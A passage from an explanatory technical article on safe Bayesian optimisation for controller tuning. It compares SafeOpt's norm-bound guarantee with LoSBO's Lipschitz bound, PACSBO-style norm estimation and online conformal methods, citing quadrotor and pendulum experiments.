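| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.95 | −1.40 | 0.58 | −0.68 |

The estimates stay the same, but the safe set now extends to about 1.2. At setting 1, the amount subtracted for uncertainty has fallen from 1.59 to 0.41. A method that only adds a margin, such as split conformal prediction with a fixed calibration set, would keep rejecting that setting however safe it was. The second measurement also makes the choice of β less important, since setting 1 would now pass with any β up to about 4.5. The safety of the test at 0.67, however, depended entirely on β being large enough.

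### The guarantee and its key assumption

In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints separate from performance. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tested during the run is safe. After enough tests, the method also finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can safely reach. It may never reach a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region.

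The guarantee requires

β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here σ measures the noise, and γ is the most information the tests so far could have provided about the unknown functions. B is an upper bound on the functions' norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions one can build by adding up bumps with the kernel's shape. The norm measures how large and rough a function is. A function that drops sharply needs large bumps of opposite sign close together, so its norm is high.

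In the example, the smoothest function through the first measurement is a single bump with a norm of 1.5. Without noise, β equals B, so setting β to 2 means assuming that the norm of g is at most 2. If the true norm were 3, the margin at setting 0.67 could be as low as −0.36, so the first step outward could break the limit.

If B is right, SafeOpt's bounds, unlike a split conformal margin, hold at all settings and all steps at once with probability 1 − δ, so the optimiser cannot make a violation more likely by choosing where to test.

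### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small four-rotor drone. In the first experiment, the method tuned two parameters of a simple controller for moving the drone by one metre. It tested no unsafe settings in 30 flights, although the search range included settings certain to cause a crash.

The second experiment used a more sophisticated controller and at first defined safety only as good tracking of the target position. Aggressive settings seemed likely to track well, but they also amplified measurement noise, and the drone crashed. Better estimates of tracking error would not have prevented this, because the constraint did not account for the amplified noise. When the researchers added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation speed, the search stopped before reaching unsafe settings.

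In the third experiment, the drone flew in a circle. What the method had learned at 1 metre per second helped it find safe settings at speeds up to 1.8 metres per second. At higher speeds, the drone would have strayed too far from its path.

These flights did not test the theorem, because the researchers fixed β at 2 instead of calculating it. They note that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each test, not over the whole run. If 30 independent tests each had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 26%. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, a 2026 paper on a method modelled on SafeOpt, also states its guarantee for each test separately. The quadrotor's good record may be partly due to the kernel, because the researchers had assumed that performance changes quickly between nearby settings, and this assumption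 proved conservative for the second controller.

### Setting the norm bound too low or too high

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They argue that the deeper problem is B, the bound on the RKHS norm. Engineers may know how fast a temperature can rise, but nobody has a reliable way to turn such knowledge into a value for B. Engineers also cannot find B by trial and error, because the tests have to be safe from the start.

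To measure the consequences, the researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 tests per run. They set δ to 1% in the versions that used a norm bound. In the last column, 100% means finding the function's highest value and 0% means ending exactly at the safety limit. LoSBO is their own method.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
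|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below 1%. But the guarantee is meant to hold for every function, and on the worst one it failed in 1,338 of 10,000 runs. An engineer with only one machine can't rely on the average, because they don't know which kind of function the machine has.

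Choosing a very high bound to be safe also prevents more runs from exploring. Even with the correct bound, 30% of runs never started exploring, and doubling it raised this to 68%. A higher bound makes the safe set smaller. In the earlier example, with B = 10, the safe set after the first measurement would extend only to about 0.15, so if the available settings were 0.2 apart, the method could not admit any new one.

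A wrong kernel can also cause violations. Fiedler and colleagues reported violations in 12.57% of all runs when the assumed length scale (the distance over which values stay closely related) was four times too long. They reported 9.43% for the worst function, which can't be lower than the overall rate, so at least one figure must be wrong. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that safety depends heavily on the kernel's parameters, which are hard to determine for an unknown function.

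### A cap on the slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, does not need B. It assumes a Lipschitz bound L, which is a cap on how steeply g can change, and a maximum size E for the measurement noise. After measuring a margin of y at one setting, it admits every setting for which

y − E − L × distance ≥ 0.

With y = 1.5, E = 0.1 and L = 2, the safe set extends to a distance of 0.7. If the engineer then measures 1.2 at that point, the set extends by another 0.55. When both assumptions are true, every test is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which of the safe settings to test, so a poor model can waste tests but cannot cause a violation.

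LoSBO keeps the original SafeOpt's assumption of a known L but replaces the norm bound with a bound on noise. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2024) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. This is more realistic than guessing a norm, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* points out that finding L is not trivial either. If the true slope in the example could reach 3, the margin at a distance of 0.7 could be as low as −0.7.

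LoSBO's results in the table come from favourable conditions. The researchers set its slope bound 10% above the steepest slope of each test function, which an engineer with an unknown machine could not calculate. Their noise bound, E, was looser, at twice the true maximum noise. LoSBO performed better than SafeOpt did with the correct norm, but there is no proof that it will find the best reachable setting.

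### Estimating the norm from measurements

Measurements give a lower bound on the norm. In the example, the first measurement shows that the norm is at least 1.5. But finite data generally cannot give an upper bound, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains, because the function may be rougher between or beyond the tested settings. Any method that estimates an upper bound therefore needs a further assumption.

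Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, bound the unknown function's norm by generating random functions that fit the measurements, averaging their norms and adding an allowance for sampling error. They assume that the true norm is no higher than the average over infinitely many such functions. For a function with a true norm of 1, the bound fell from 5.71 with 5 measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. In another example, where the true norm was 2, SafeOpt with an assumed bound of B = 0.4 tested an unsafe setting, while PACSBO started from a similarly optimistic assumption and stayed safe. PACSBO also tuned a real pendulum without failure in 15 samples. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption about the average norm can fail when the true function is very rough and there are few measurements, as there always are at the start.

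Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, improved the estimate and proved that the whole procedure is safe under a different assumption, that the true norm is another draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. With 1,000 random functions, the method can discard almost 80 of the largest norms and use the largest one left. At the settings in the experiments, all tests are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 89%, and this guarantee itself holds with 99% confidence. This is much weaker than SafeOpt's guarantee of 99% safety with δ = 1% and a correct norm bound.

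The estimate was too low for only 2 of 200 test functions. However, the researchers built those functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the assumption is more plausible for them than for a real machine. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function. The method therefore has the same weakness as Bayesian shrinkage, although its estimate can improve with more measurements.

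On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt did not find the best setting in the time allowed when its assumed bound on the norm, B, was 25, and it tested unsafe settings when B was 1. The new method found the best setting without testing any unsafe ones. It also improved performance safely on six simulated control tasks and in 30 tests on a real pendulum.

Part of the improvement came from estimating separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. A function may be smooth there and rough elsewhere, especially where a machine becomes unstable. For example, a controller that multiplies an error by 0.9999 at every step slowly eliminates it, while one that multiplies it by 1.0001 makes it grow exponentially. Local norms avoid excessive caution caused by roughness far away. But if the roughness begins just past the last tested setting, measurements on the safe side may show little sign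 of it.

Some recent work tries to remove the assumption that the norm is known, but *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) keeps it while dealing with different kinds of measurement noise.

### Allowing a chosen share of violations

The method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the shape of g, but in exchange it allows a chosen share of tests to be unsafe. It keeps a running score that rises after every unsafe test and falls after every safe one. When the score is zero or less, β is 0 and the method makes no allowance for error in the estimates. As the score approaches 1, β grows without limit, and at 1 or above the method tests only the settings known to be safe from the start.

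Suppose the plan is to run 50 tests, of which at most 30% may be unsafe, and the score starts at 0. With the step size used in the experiments, one unsafe test raises the score to 1.45, so the next test must use a setting from the original safe set. That safe test lowers the score to 0.90, which gives a β of 1.6, and another lowers β to about 0.4. The method adjusts β based on its own violations, whereas SafeOpt needs β to be set correctly in advance.

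In simulations with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the run, although its target was zero. The conformal method kept its rate below 30% throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. With the right kernel and a sufficiently high norm bound, SafeOpt reached about 83% with no violations. The conformal method, with a 10% violation target, reached 84.5%, so permitting violations gained only about 1.5 percentage points.

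The safety measurements in these simulations had no noise. A second version, for noisy measurements, counts a test as unsafe unless the measured margin is well above zero. It needs a bound on how often large errors occur, and it keeps the violation rate below the target with a chosen probability instead of with certainty.

Zhang and colleagues state the guarantee for any target above zero, which is too general. If the target is 1% and there are 20 tests, a single violation makes the rate 5%, and without assumptions about g, the first step outward could be a violation. Because the target must allow at least one unsafe test, the method is better suited to recommending films, where the researchers count any rating below 4 out of 5 as a violation, than to tuning a drone that a single crash could destroy.
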